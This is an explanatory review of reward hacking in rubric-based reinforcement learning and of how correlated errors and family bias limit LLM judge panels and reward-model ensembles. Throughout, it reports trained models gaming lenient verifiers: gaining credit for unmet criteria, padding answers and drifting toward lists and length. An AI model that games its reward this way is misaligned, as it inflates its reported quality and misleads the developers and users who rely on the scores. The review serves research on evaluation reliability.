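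## Reinforcement learning against rubrics graded by a language model

Search teams can choose whether to build a judge into their system, but reinforcement learning always includes one, because training changes the model to raise its score. In mathematics and coding, a program can produce the score by checking the final answer or running the code. No program can check medical advice or an explanation of a scientific idea, so developers increasingly write a *rubric* for each question, which lists what a good answer should contain or avoid. A language model called the verifier then marks each answer against the rubric. The verifier is therefore the selection judge, and the rubric is also part of the judgment.

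### How a rubric becomes a reward

Every criterion has a weight w, which is positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable. The verifier gives it a mark g, which is 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

R = (Σ w × g for desirable criteria + Σ |w| × (1 − g) for undesirable criteria) / Σ |w| for all criteria

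Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever. The rubric gives 5 points for saying when to see a doctor and 3 for stating how often to give paracetamol. Recommending aspirin has a weight of −4, and an answer that avoids it earns 4 points. An answer that says when to see a doctor, omits the paracetamol timing and doesn't mention aspirin earns a reward of (5 + 4) / 12 = 0.75. If the verifier wrongly accepts "give paracetamol regularly" as stating the timing, the reward rises to 1.

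As with image generators, training makes the higher-scoring answers in each group more likely. If the verifier often accepts vague wording, the model can learn to write vaguely.

Marking every answer on every criterion is expensive, which encourages developers to use small verifiers. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fixed and trained a simple classifier on its internal activations to reproduce GPT-4o's marks. Training a model with this judge's marks as the reward raised the model's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts raised the score to 0.594 and needed 10.7 times as much judging time. The small judge is built on a Qwen model, but it learnt from GPT-4o when a criterion counts as met, so an evaluation by an OpenAI model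 would not be independent of it.

### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues tested what happens when the verifier is weak. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. For each subject, they trained it once with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI, keeping everything else the same. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the answers with the same rubrics and prompt. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical marks and 76% of science marks. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

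Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier now marked as met but had not marked as met at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

Here is an invented example for one question:

| Criterion | Weight | Verifier, step 100 | Verifier, step 125 | Panel members who accept it, step 125 |
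|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | not met | met | 3 |
| B | 4 | not met | met | 0 |
| C | 3 | not met | met | 1 |
| D | 2 | met | met | 0 |

The new credits are A, B and C, with a total weight of 12. Only B counts as exploitation, so the rate is 4/12, or 33%. C doesn't count because one panel member accepts it, and D doesn't count because the verifier had already credited it. With a majority vote instead of unanimity, C would count too and the rate would be 58%.

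### Results with the weak and strong verifiers

| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two thirds of the newly credited weight was for things that no panel member could find in the answers. This share was no lower with larger models. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the run with Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, it again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

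The rate can rise even if a model isn't learning to exploit its verifier, because each check uses new answers on which the verifier can make new random mistakes. If real improvement slows while those mistakes continue, they will make up a larger share of the new credits. But random mistakes wouldn't keep pushing the average reward up, and GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising until the end of training or very close to it. The panel's reward for the same medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then stayed roughly level and ended at 0.36. So the weak verifier produced a real gain by the panel's standards, but the later part of the reported gain was mostly inflation.

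Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, an external set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The score of the model trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain, although the paper reports a quarter. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

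The training did not use HealthBench's rubrics, but HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, comes from OpenAI, as do both verifiers used in training. Any preference arising from that shared origin should have hidden the decline, so the fall is more convincing than a rise would have been. Each condition had only one training run, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the gap between the two curves.

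### Which mistakes the verifiers made

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 cases in which a verifier gave new credit that the panel unanimously rejected. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each mistake in a sentence, and a smaller OpenAI model sorted the descriptions into three types:

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion asks for several things, for example three symptoms, and the verifier accepts an answer that gives only some of them.
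- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The answer leaves out the required claim, or the reason that should go with it, and the verifier treats it as if it were there.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The answer is on the right topic or mentions a related idea, and the verifier accepts this in place of the specific claim.

The first type is the most common even though the marking prompt tells the verifier to reject a criterion if any part of it is missing. A clearer instruction is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

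GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two models made the different types in nearly the same proportions. Those proportions barely changed during training or between medicine and science. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the mistakes reflect basic limits of rubric marking rather than the weaknesses of one model. That may be right, but both verifiers come from OpenAI, and so do the models that described and sorted the mistakes. Testing a verifier from another company would help show whether the pattern is universal.

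### The relative on the panel

The panel also includes a judge, GPT-5.4, that is related to both verifiers. The unanimity rule limits the effect of this relation, because a case counts as exploitation only if all three judges reject a criterion that the verifier accepted. If GPT-5.4 shares the verifier's mistake, it accepts the criterion too, and the case doesn't count. Including GPT-5.4 can therefore lower the measured exploitation rate but never raise it.

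The rule misses mistakes that Gemini and Claude also share with the verifier, and it doesn't help when all three judges are too strict. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, which is true only if the panel's unanimous rejections are correct. They compared the judges with about 3,200 expert marks in each subject, on other rubrics and on answers from older GPT-4 models. On macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally and is 100 for perfect agreement, the panel members scored between 79 and 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76. Because GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel did, some of the 15 to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected in GPT-OSS-120B's runs may have been deserved.

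GPT-5.4 might also share more mistakes with GPT-OSS-120B than with the older GPT-4o-mini, which would make the strong verifier look better than it is. Recomputing the rates with only Gemini and Claude would test this. GPT-OSS-120B is still more accurate than GPT-4o-mini when both are compared with the expert marks, though by less than the exploitation rates might suggest.

### A diagnostic that needs no judge

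Running three large models on every criterion is too expensive for routine use, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the trained model itself. Their *self-internalization gap* works as follows:

1. Show the model the rubric along with the question and let it write ten answers.
2. Calculate how probable the same model finds each answer, once with the rubric in view and once without it.
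3. Subtract the first figure from the second, using the average log-probability per token, and average over 300 questions.

The gap is normally negative, because an answer written with the rubric in view is less likely under the model when the rubric is removed. As the gap approaches zero, the model increasingly writes answers that meet the rubric's criteria without seeing it. The answers written with the rubric make a good target. In medicine, the panel scored the untrained model's answers at 0.75 when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't.

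In each of the four runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two quantities that both rise during training will often correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. The gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward in every run, whereas the verifier's own reward peaked at or near the end. With the weak verifier, a developer could therefore have used the gap to stop training at about the right time, instead of following the verifier's reward and training too long.

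This calculation doesn't use a judge, so a judge's preferences can't affect it. But it measures progress towards the rubric, and it would show steady improvement even if the rubric's criteria were wrong.

### When the judges share a rubric

The second half of the study tests the rubrics themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 questions from the untrained model and the medical model trained with the strong verifier. The same three panel models judged the answers with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

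For the judgments without a rubric, the models rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward including things. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. The formula allows negative weights, but the training rubrics had none. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble.

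After training, the model's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The share of inclusion criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Among answers to the same question, those that met more inclusion criteria tended to make more claims and more incorrect claims, but the proportion of incorrect claims was no higher. This suggests that the model made more errors mainly because it said more. The evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria that penalize specific faults as a direct test.

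A reporting judge unrelated to the verifier would still have missed all this if it had used the same rubric. In the simple model of inflation, whatever the rubric leaves out is part of the shared error L, no matter who made the judges. The search systems that had access to their evaluators' nuggets had a similar advantage, because scoring against a list of required facts rewards a system for covering the list. Combining several verifiers in the reward would not fix this, since they would all use the same incomplete rubric.

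It is less certain that the untrained model's answers were really better. The instructions for judging without a rubric told the judges to pay special attention to false claims, and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That is reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's style, and no people rated the answers.

The result was also weaker on HealthBench's questions. Among questions with a clear majority on both sides, judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 57%, compared with 82% for the original questions. The trained model's answers to HealthBench were shorter than those to the original questions, and its average overall rating was only 0.24 points below the untrained model's. The rubric problem probably exists in both cases, but its size depends heavily on the questions and on what the judges are told to value.

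A better verifier helped with both problems. When GPT-5.4 judged overall quality without a rubric, the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier had lost 2.26 points, and the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B had lost 0.95. The corresponding science models had lost 1.65 and 0.31 points.

### Published gains rescored by another family

Few developers have a panel like this, but some have rescored their results with a judge from another company. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, did so twice while demonstrating their software for rubric evaluation. They first trained a small Qwen model to follow complex instructions, with Gemini-3-Flash as the verifier. They then used Gemini's scores to improve the instructions of an agent that reviews scientific papers. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, also changed instructions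 instead of model weights. Their optimiser used scores from two small OpenAI models to rewrite the prompts of an agent that writes reports with citations.

| System | Gain with the original judge | Gain with the other family's judge | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and Callison-Burch, trained model | +0.039 (Gemini-3-Flash) | +0.023 (GPT-5.4-mini) | 81 prompts |
| Rao and Callison-Burch, reviewing agent | +0.38 (Gemini-3-Flash) | +0.16 (GPT-5.4-mini) | 10 papers |
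| Lumer and colleagues, research agent | +0.069 (OpenAI models) | +0.129 (Claude Opus 4.8) | 12 tasks |

Inflation may not explain all of the drop from 0.039 to 0.023, because the judge wasn't the only thing that changed. Rao and Callison-Burch had picked the best of ten checkpoints by Gemini's scores on the same 81 prompts, so the first figure is probably partly luck. GPT-5.4-mini then graded newly written answers. Its estimate is also too imprecise to rule out either a gain as large as Gemini's or no gain at all (p = 0.24). The trained model's answers became a third shorter on the validation prompts, so training on a rubric doesn't always produce longer text.

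The reviewing agent shows a larger drop, from 0.38 to 0.16. The two best versions also switched order, with Gemini scoring the automatically improved instructions slightly above a set curated by experts (0.85 to 0.82) and GPT-5.4-mini scoring them slightly below (0.74 to 0.78). The second test again used new text, and ten papers are far too few to settle such small differences. The main finding, that the revised instructions beat a vague one-line version, held with both judges.

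In Lumer and colleagues' study, the gain nearly doubled when Claude was the judge, but its size is uncertain because it was measured on only twelve tasks. Judging by the spread of results across the study's 500 held-out tasks, the average gain on twelve tasks has a margin of error of about ±0.2. The difference between the two judges' gains is more reliable than either gain alone because both judges scored the same tasks, but the paper gives no error bar for it. One author also labelled 48 citations without seeing the judges' verdicts. The OpenAI relevance judge disagreed with ten of these labels, each time by withholding credit, so excessive strictness may have hidden part of the gain.

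In the same study, the gain fell from 0.202 on the 24 tasks used to choose the best prompt to 0.079 on 500 held-out tasks scored by the same judges. Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of memorised answers to training questions, but these barely helped, even on those questions. Lumer and colleagues attribute the drop to choosing a winner on few tasks with a noisy judge, which is the private error e in the simple model. If they had also changed the judge for the held-out tasks, a reader could easily have mistaken the drop for evidence of a related judge's bias.

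### A leaderboard with a second judge

In *MDMR-Bench*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) rescored a leaderboard instead of a training gain. Their benchmark has 2,390 tasks in which an image generator must combine elements from several pictures. Gemini-3-Pro wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each task and answered them for every generated image. Because Google makes Gemini and two of the leading generators, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer the same questions about images from ten of the eleven generators.

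| Generator | Score with Gemini-3-Pro | Score with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 88.8 | 86.4 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 85.1 | 81.2 |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 81.2 | 78.4 |
| Seedream 5.0 (ByteDance) | 78.8 | 74.7 |
| Seedream 4.0 (ByteDance) | 77.8 | 75.5 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 77.5 | 75.2 |

The first three places and the order of the four open models further down stayed the same. Only places four to six changed, where the scores were within about a point of each other. On a subset of 101 tasks, Seedream 5.0's score varied by 3 points between repeated runs, so chance could explain the new order.

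The results show a slight sign of family preference. On average, the two OpenAI generators tie with the two Google ones when Gemini is the judge and lead them by 1.0 point when GPT-5.4 is. The home-advantage formula gives about half a point, which is small compared with the differences between most of the generators. Zheng and colleagues also conclude that the judge's family has little effect.

The second judge could change only the answers to the checklist, because the questions were still Gemini's. The human check was otherwise careful, but it used Gemini's questions too. Five annotators answered 5,924 checklist questions without knowing which generator had made each image. Gemini and GPT-5.4 each agreed with the annotators' majority vote on 85% of them, which supports the models' marking. In a separate audit, people found only 37 of 2,962 questions wrong, ambiguous or unanswerable, but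 they did not check for questions missing from the list.

Each of these teams decided whether to rescore, which judge to use and how many cases to include. A team whose gain disappeared under a second judge would have had less reason to publish the comparison. The results show that some gains and rankings survive a change of judge, which would be unlikely if they came entirely from one model family's preferences. The typical size of the inflation remains unclear, because two gains shrank and one grew, and in each case the sample was too small or something besides the judge had changed. None of these comparisons replaced the rubric, a change that reversed the verdict in Mahmoud and colleagues' study.

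### Gains tested without the training rubric

Two other studies tested their models with measures that did not use the training rubric. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a larger Qwen model to write the rubrics and grade answers against them. They then tested the trained model on three kinds of reasoning outside its training data. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, its scores rose by 5.9 points on moral reasoning and 8.9 on legal reasoning. Its score on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems with exact answers, rose by 4.3 points.

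Claude isn't fully independent, because an earlier Claude model was one of the four whose answers guided the rubrics. But Claude Sonnet 4 and the Qwen verifier tend to make opposite mistakes. On 100 marks that people had checked, the Qwen verifier gave undeserved credit 16 times and withheld deserved credit once, while Claude gave undeserved credit once and withheld deserved credit 13 times. A model that had mainly learnt to exploit a lenient verifier should have done badly with a strict one. The people checking the marks could see the judges' verdicts, which may have influenced them. MuSR uses no judge, so it provides cleaner evidence, though from a single training run.

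Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) separate the rubric's contribution more clearly in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They trained a small Qwen model to rewrite search queries, using a reward that combined a retrieval score with a rubric based on about 100 expert-graded examples. They then checked whether any of the top three passages contained a known answer, on about 9,000 held-out questions. The success rate was 71.9% both for the original questions and for those rewritten by a model trained on the retrieval score alone. Adding the rubric raised it to between 73.6% and 74.0%, depending on the rubric's weight. Two judges that didn't see the rubric, including one from a different family than the verifier, also rated the final answers slightly higher, at 0.755 instead of 0.743 on a scale from 0 to 1. The retrieval score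 measures almost the same thing as the test, but training on it alone produced no gain, so the improvement must have come from what the rubric added.

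## How many independent opinions a panel of judges gives

Asking a second company's model, or several models at once, helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Nine judges that all misread the same answers give little more information than one. Researchers have measured how much models' mistakes overlap by giving many models the same questions and comparing their errors.

### Counting effective votes

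The *error correlation* r between two judges is the correlation between their lists of results, where each list has a 1 for every item the judge gets wrong and a 0 for every item it gets right. It is 0 if the judges err together only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they err on exactly the same items.

A formula named after the survey statistician Leslie Kish turns r into an *effective number of judges*. If each judge's error has variance σ² and every two judges correlate at r, the average of k judges has an error variance of σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. The average of n independent judges has an error variance of σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives

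n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven companies (two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek). On the main dataset, the mean correlation over the 36 pairs of judges was 0.391, so n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Five of these judges already give 1.96 effective votes on average. Adding more similar judges can't raise n_eff above 1/r, or about 2.6. In the simple model of inflation, extra judges average out the private error e but leave the shared error L.

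### The nine-judge study

The judges labelled pairs of sentences, each a premise and a hypothesis, by whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. If the premise is that a man is playing guitar on stage, it probably neither implies nor contradicts the hypothesis that he is a professional musician, though some people would say it implies it. The pairs came from ChaosNLI, which has labels from 100 people for each pair, and Kohli counted the most common human label as correct.

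Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets. MNLI and SNLI both use this task, while AlphaNLI has the judge pick the more plausible of two hypotheses. A fourth test used 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, which labels the better answer in each pair.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes from nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
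| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy if the judges were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The predictions for the three sentence datasets come from a simulation. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, estimated each judge's pattern of mistakes in each group, and had simulated judges with those patterns vote independently. On MNLI, such a panel would be right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real panel.

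The best single judge roughly matched the panel on MNLI and clearly beat it on the other three datasets. But a developer can't tell which judge is best without an answer key. The average judge scored 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random.

All nine judges gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges had been independent, the error rate would have been about 0.02%. Unanimous labels were still more accurate than split ones, since the panel was right on only 63.1% of the items where the judges disagreed.

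### Weighting the votes

Kohli tried three alternatives to counting every vote equally. The Dawid-Skene method estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone. Accuracy weighting uses the correct labels to give more weight to more accurate judges. The third method also uses the correct labels, and gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap with the others'. On MNLI, the three methods scored 70.7%, 72.2% and 72.4%, in that order, and a simple majority scored 72.0%. The first two closed at most 11% of the gap to the accuracy predicted for independent judges on any dataset. The third closed 21% of it on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

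The results don't quite support Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from such a panel. Giving all the weight to one judge is also a weighting scheme, and on SNLI the best judge alone would have closed nearly half of the gap. Accuracy weighting also got only a weak test, because weights proportional to accuracy barely differ from equal ones when most judges score between 65% and 85%. The results more firmly support the conclusion that developers without an answer key have no reliable way to get much more out of these nine judges.

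### Ambiguous items and labelling conventions

Judges can also err together because an item is ambiguous, which would make people err together too. Kohli estimates that human panels give 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the model panel. Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels at random from the 100 for each item. This removes the effect of individual annotators' habits, so the simulated people's errors can correlate only because some items are harder than others. The errors of real annotators who share a background would probably correlate more.

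For the same reason, the human figure is a useful estimate of how much correlation ambiguity alone produces. On MNLI, 5.8 effective votes from ten people corresponds to a mean correlation of about 0.08. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation was 0.06. The models' actual correlation was 0.39, so ambiguity appears to explain only a small part of it. However, both estimates measure difficulty by how much people disagree, so they would miss any items that people find easy but every language model finds hard.

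Two other results support this. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still gave only 2.67 effective votes. RewardBench, which has a fixed correct choice for every pair, had the fewest effective votes of all.

Some of the shared errors may come from differences in how the judges and people apply the labels. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items. On 26 of these, the most common mistake was to choose "contradiction" when the correct label was something else, although only 16.5% of the correct labels were contradictions. Kohli's prompt used the technical terms "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" instead of phrases like "definitely true" and "might be true", which crowdworkers often get, so the judges may have applied a stricter definition. On average, 35% of people also chose the panel's wrong answer on these items, so some of the errors are defensible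 readings.

If a developer wants to predict human verdicts, a convention that the judges share and people don't is still a shared error. Better instructions might remove it, although Kohli's attempts didn't. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels left n_eff between 2.15 and 2.17. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered n_eff to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

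### Thirty-two judges

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports that 32 judges gave only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes on the three ChaosNLI tasks. The paper also compares the split of the judges' votes with the split of human opinion, which might be 60% for one label, 30% for another and 10% for the third. The 32 judges matched the human split about as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels would, depending on the task. By extrapolation, an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth 2.4 to 4.0 human labels.

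A third count, which measures how varied the judges' errors are, gave higher values, between 4.2 and 6.5. It uses squared correlations in Kish's formula instead of plain ones, and squaring makes them smaller (0.4 becomes 0.16), which raises the count. A higher count doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate panel, because Li and colleagues constructed a small panel whose errors became more varied while its match to human opinion got worse. An effective number of judges therefore means little unless the evaluator also says what it counts.

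Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two judges in each. This raised the variety count by 25 to 56% but accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower, so the strongest judges were partly redundant. Choosing the swaps required the correct labels.

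### The same wrong answers from different companies

Kohli's correlation records only whether two judges are wrong together, while Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers. On the leaderboard of 349 models, two models that both erred gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time. Across 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%. Each HELM question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree 33% of the time.

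On HELM, sharing a developer adds only about 2 percentage points to the agreement, compared with 7 on the larger leaderboard. Accuracy matters more on HELM. In the regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on 13.5 points more of their joint errors than two average models do. On the larger leaderboard the same step adds 5 points, less than a shared developer or a shared architecture does. These characteristics explain 61% of the variation between pairs on HELM and 34% on the larger leaderboard, leaving much of it unexplained.

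This overlap changes a model's score when another model serves as the answer key. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a weaker model answers 60 correctly. On the 20 questions that the judge gets wrong, the weaker model is right on 5 and wrong on 15. The judge gives it credit for the 55 questions that both get right, plus any of the 15 on which both choose the same wrong answer. If they choose the same wrong answer on 5 of the 15 (33%), the weaker model scores 60, which is its true score. If they do so on 9 (60%), it scores 64.

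Kim and colleagues tested this with the most accurate model from each company as the judge. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it can't give credit for correct answers to questions it gets wrong itself.

### Similarity and judges' scores

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them, whatever their origin. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the researchers corrected for this with a measure they call CAPA:

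κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its stated probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected between two unrelated models with the same accuracies as these two. Suppose two models each put an average probability of 0.7 on the correct answer to four-option questions. Their chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.76, κ = (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The correction treats all questions as equally hard, so two models also count as similar if they merely do worse on the same difficult questions.

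Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. They measured how similar each judge was to each model using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Better models also tend to be more similar to a good judge, but when they controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice version the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

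This need not reflect a preference for a familiar style, because a judge that makes the same factual error as the model it is marking will accept the wrong answer, as in the worked example above. The control for accuracy is also imperfect, because a model's multiple-choice score may not match the quality of its free-text answers. Whatever the cause, excluding the judge's own company from a leaderboard doesn't remove the bias, because the most similar model may come from another company. Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

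### A different kind of judge

A judge with a different design might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested this with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The researchers compared both with low-cost 2026 judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on seven benchmarks with human labels.

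On the 84 errors that Jev made with the most confidence, the three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases. Independent errors would have produced about 50%. For the Decider the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Combining the judges into a jury never significantly beat the most accurate single judge.

Conventions may again explain part of the overlap. On essays by language learners, people put 36% of their ratings in the top two levels, while Jev and the LLM judges put at most 4% there. The judges worked from a rewritten rubric, so they may have lacked guidance that the raters had. But the Decider did nearly as well on these essays as the raters did when compared with one another. Human disagreement also matters, since most of Jev's confident errors were on items that the raters disagreed about.

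The Decider is related to the other judges despite its different design. Its developers fine-tuned it from a Qwen model and labeled some of its training data with a model from the same family as the OpenAI judge. Jev's training data is undisclosed.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers who train a system on a judge's scores can also combine several judges in the reward, hoping the system can't exploit them all at once. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with the reward models described in the first section, which came from five pretraining runs that differed only in random seed.

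Their scores for single reward models show how much a shared pretraining run matters. With the largest models, choosing the best of 64 summaries raised the average reward by 2.21, as scored by the reward model that made the choice. The gain was 11% smaller (1.96) when scored by other reward models from the same pretraining run, and 24% smaller (1.68) when scored by reward models from different runs.

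The researchers then averaged five reward models at a time and used the average to choose the best of 64 summaries. A larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with ordinary, unselected ones:

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining and different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

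The evaluator had learnt from the same preference data as the reward models, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a second evaluator, Google's PaLM 2, which hadn't seen that data. Its ratings confirmed that ensembles beat single reward models. On summaries, they also favoured the ensemble with different pretraining seeds, but on dialogue the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly. In reinforcement learning, PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking than the related evaluator did, which is direct evidence that a judge trained on the same preference data can miss a decline.

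No ensemble prevented reward hacking altogether. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, about half of its answers became lists, although lists made up only about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length, and summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers. All ensemble members rewarded these changes, so averaging their scores made no difference.

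Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, analyse a system optimised against the average of n reward models from the same source, such as repeated training runs. They prove that as n grows, the result approaches that of optimising against the source's average reward, with the difference shrinking in proportion to 1/√n. The ensemble therefore ends up with the right reward if the source's average is correct, but if all the reward models share a bias, the system ends up optimised for that bias, however large the ensemble.

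### When a panel helps

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for panels. On six datasets, its panel of smaller models from different families did better than a single large judge, showed less bias towards its own members' families and cost less than a seventh as much. This is compatible with Kohli's results, because a panel can beat a particular large judge, and protect against an unlucky choice of judge, while still giving far fewer independent opinions than it has members.

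Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) asked in *Judging the Judges* whether two judges make a better training reward than one. They trained a small Qwen model on medical questions with rubrics and tested it on HealthBench, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. One or two judges rated each answer during training. In the masked versions, training ignored any answer on which the two judges' ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale. The best version also gave more weight to the judge that was more certain of its rating. To check the results, the researchers had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from an unrelated family, regrade the same answers.

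| Judges used in training | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disagreements masked | 34.7 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, masked and weighted by certainty | 36.4 | 35.5 |

The plain average of Gemini and DeepSeek did worse than DeepSeek alone. Masking the disagreements, which affected about 5% of answers, put the pair ahead of DeepSeek when GPT-4o-mini was the grader, but behind it when GLM was. The best version came first with both graders, so its advantage is better supported.

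Scores from the second grader also show some favouritism. When GLM replaced GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as its judge lost 3.1 points, the model trained with DeepSeek lost 0.7, and a model trained with GPT-4o lost 5.1.

Masking does not reliably improve results. In a test on 1,000 of the questions, a threshold of 30% improved the Gemini and DeepSeek pair, but 25% and 35% both scored lower than no masking. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with an answer key, the best version scored 41.2% and the best single judge's model scored 40.6%, a difference that could easily be chance.

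Nevertheless, it makes sense that masking would work better than averaging, because if two judges give very different ratings, at least one must be far off, and averaging keeps half of that judge's error. In later runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating on 99.6% of the masked answers. In the cases that Liu and colleagues describe, it had overlooked a missing or contradicted rubric item. Masking therefore removes credit that only the lenient judge would give, but not errors that both judges make, because then they agree.

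### What a different family name buys

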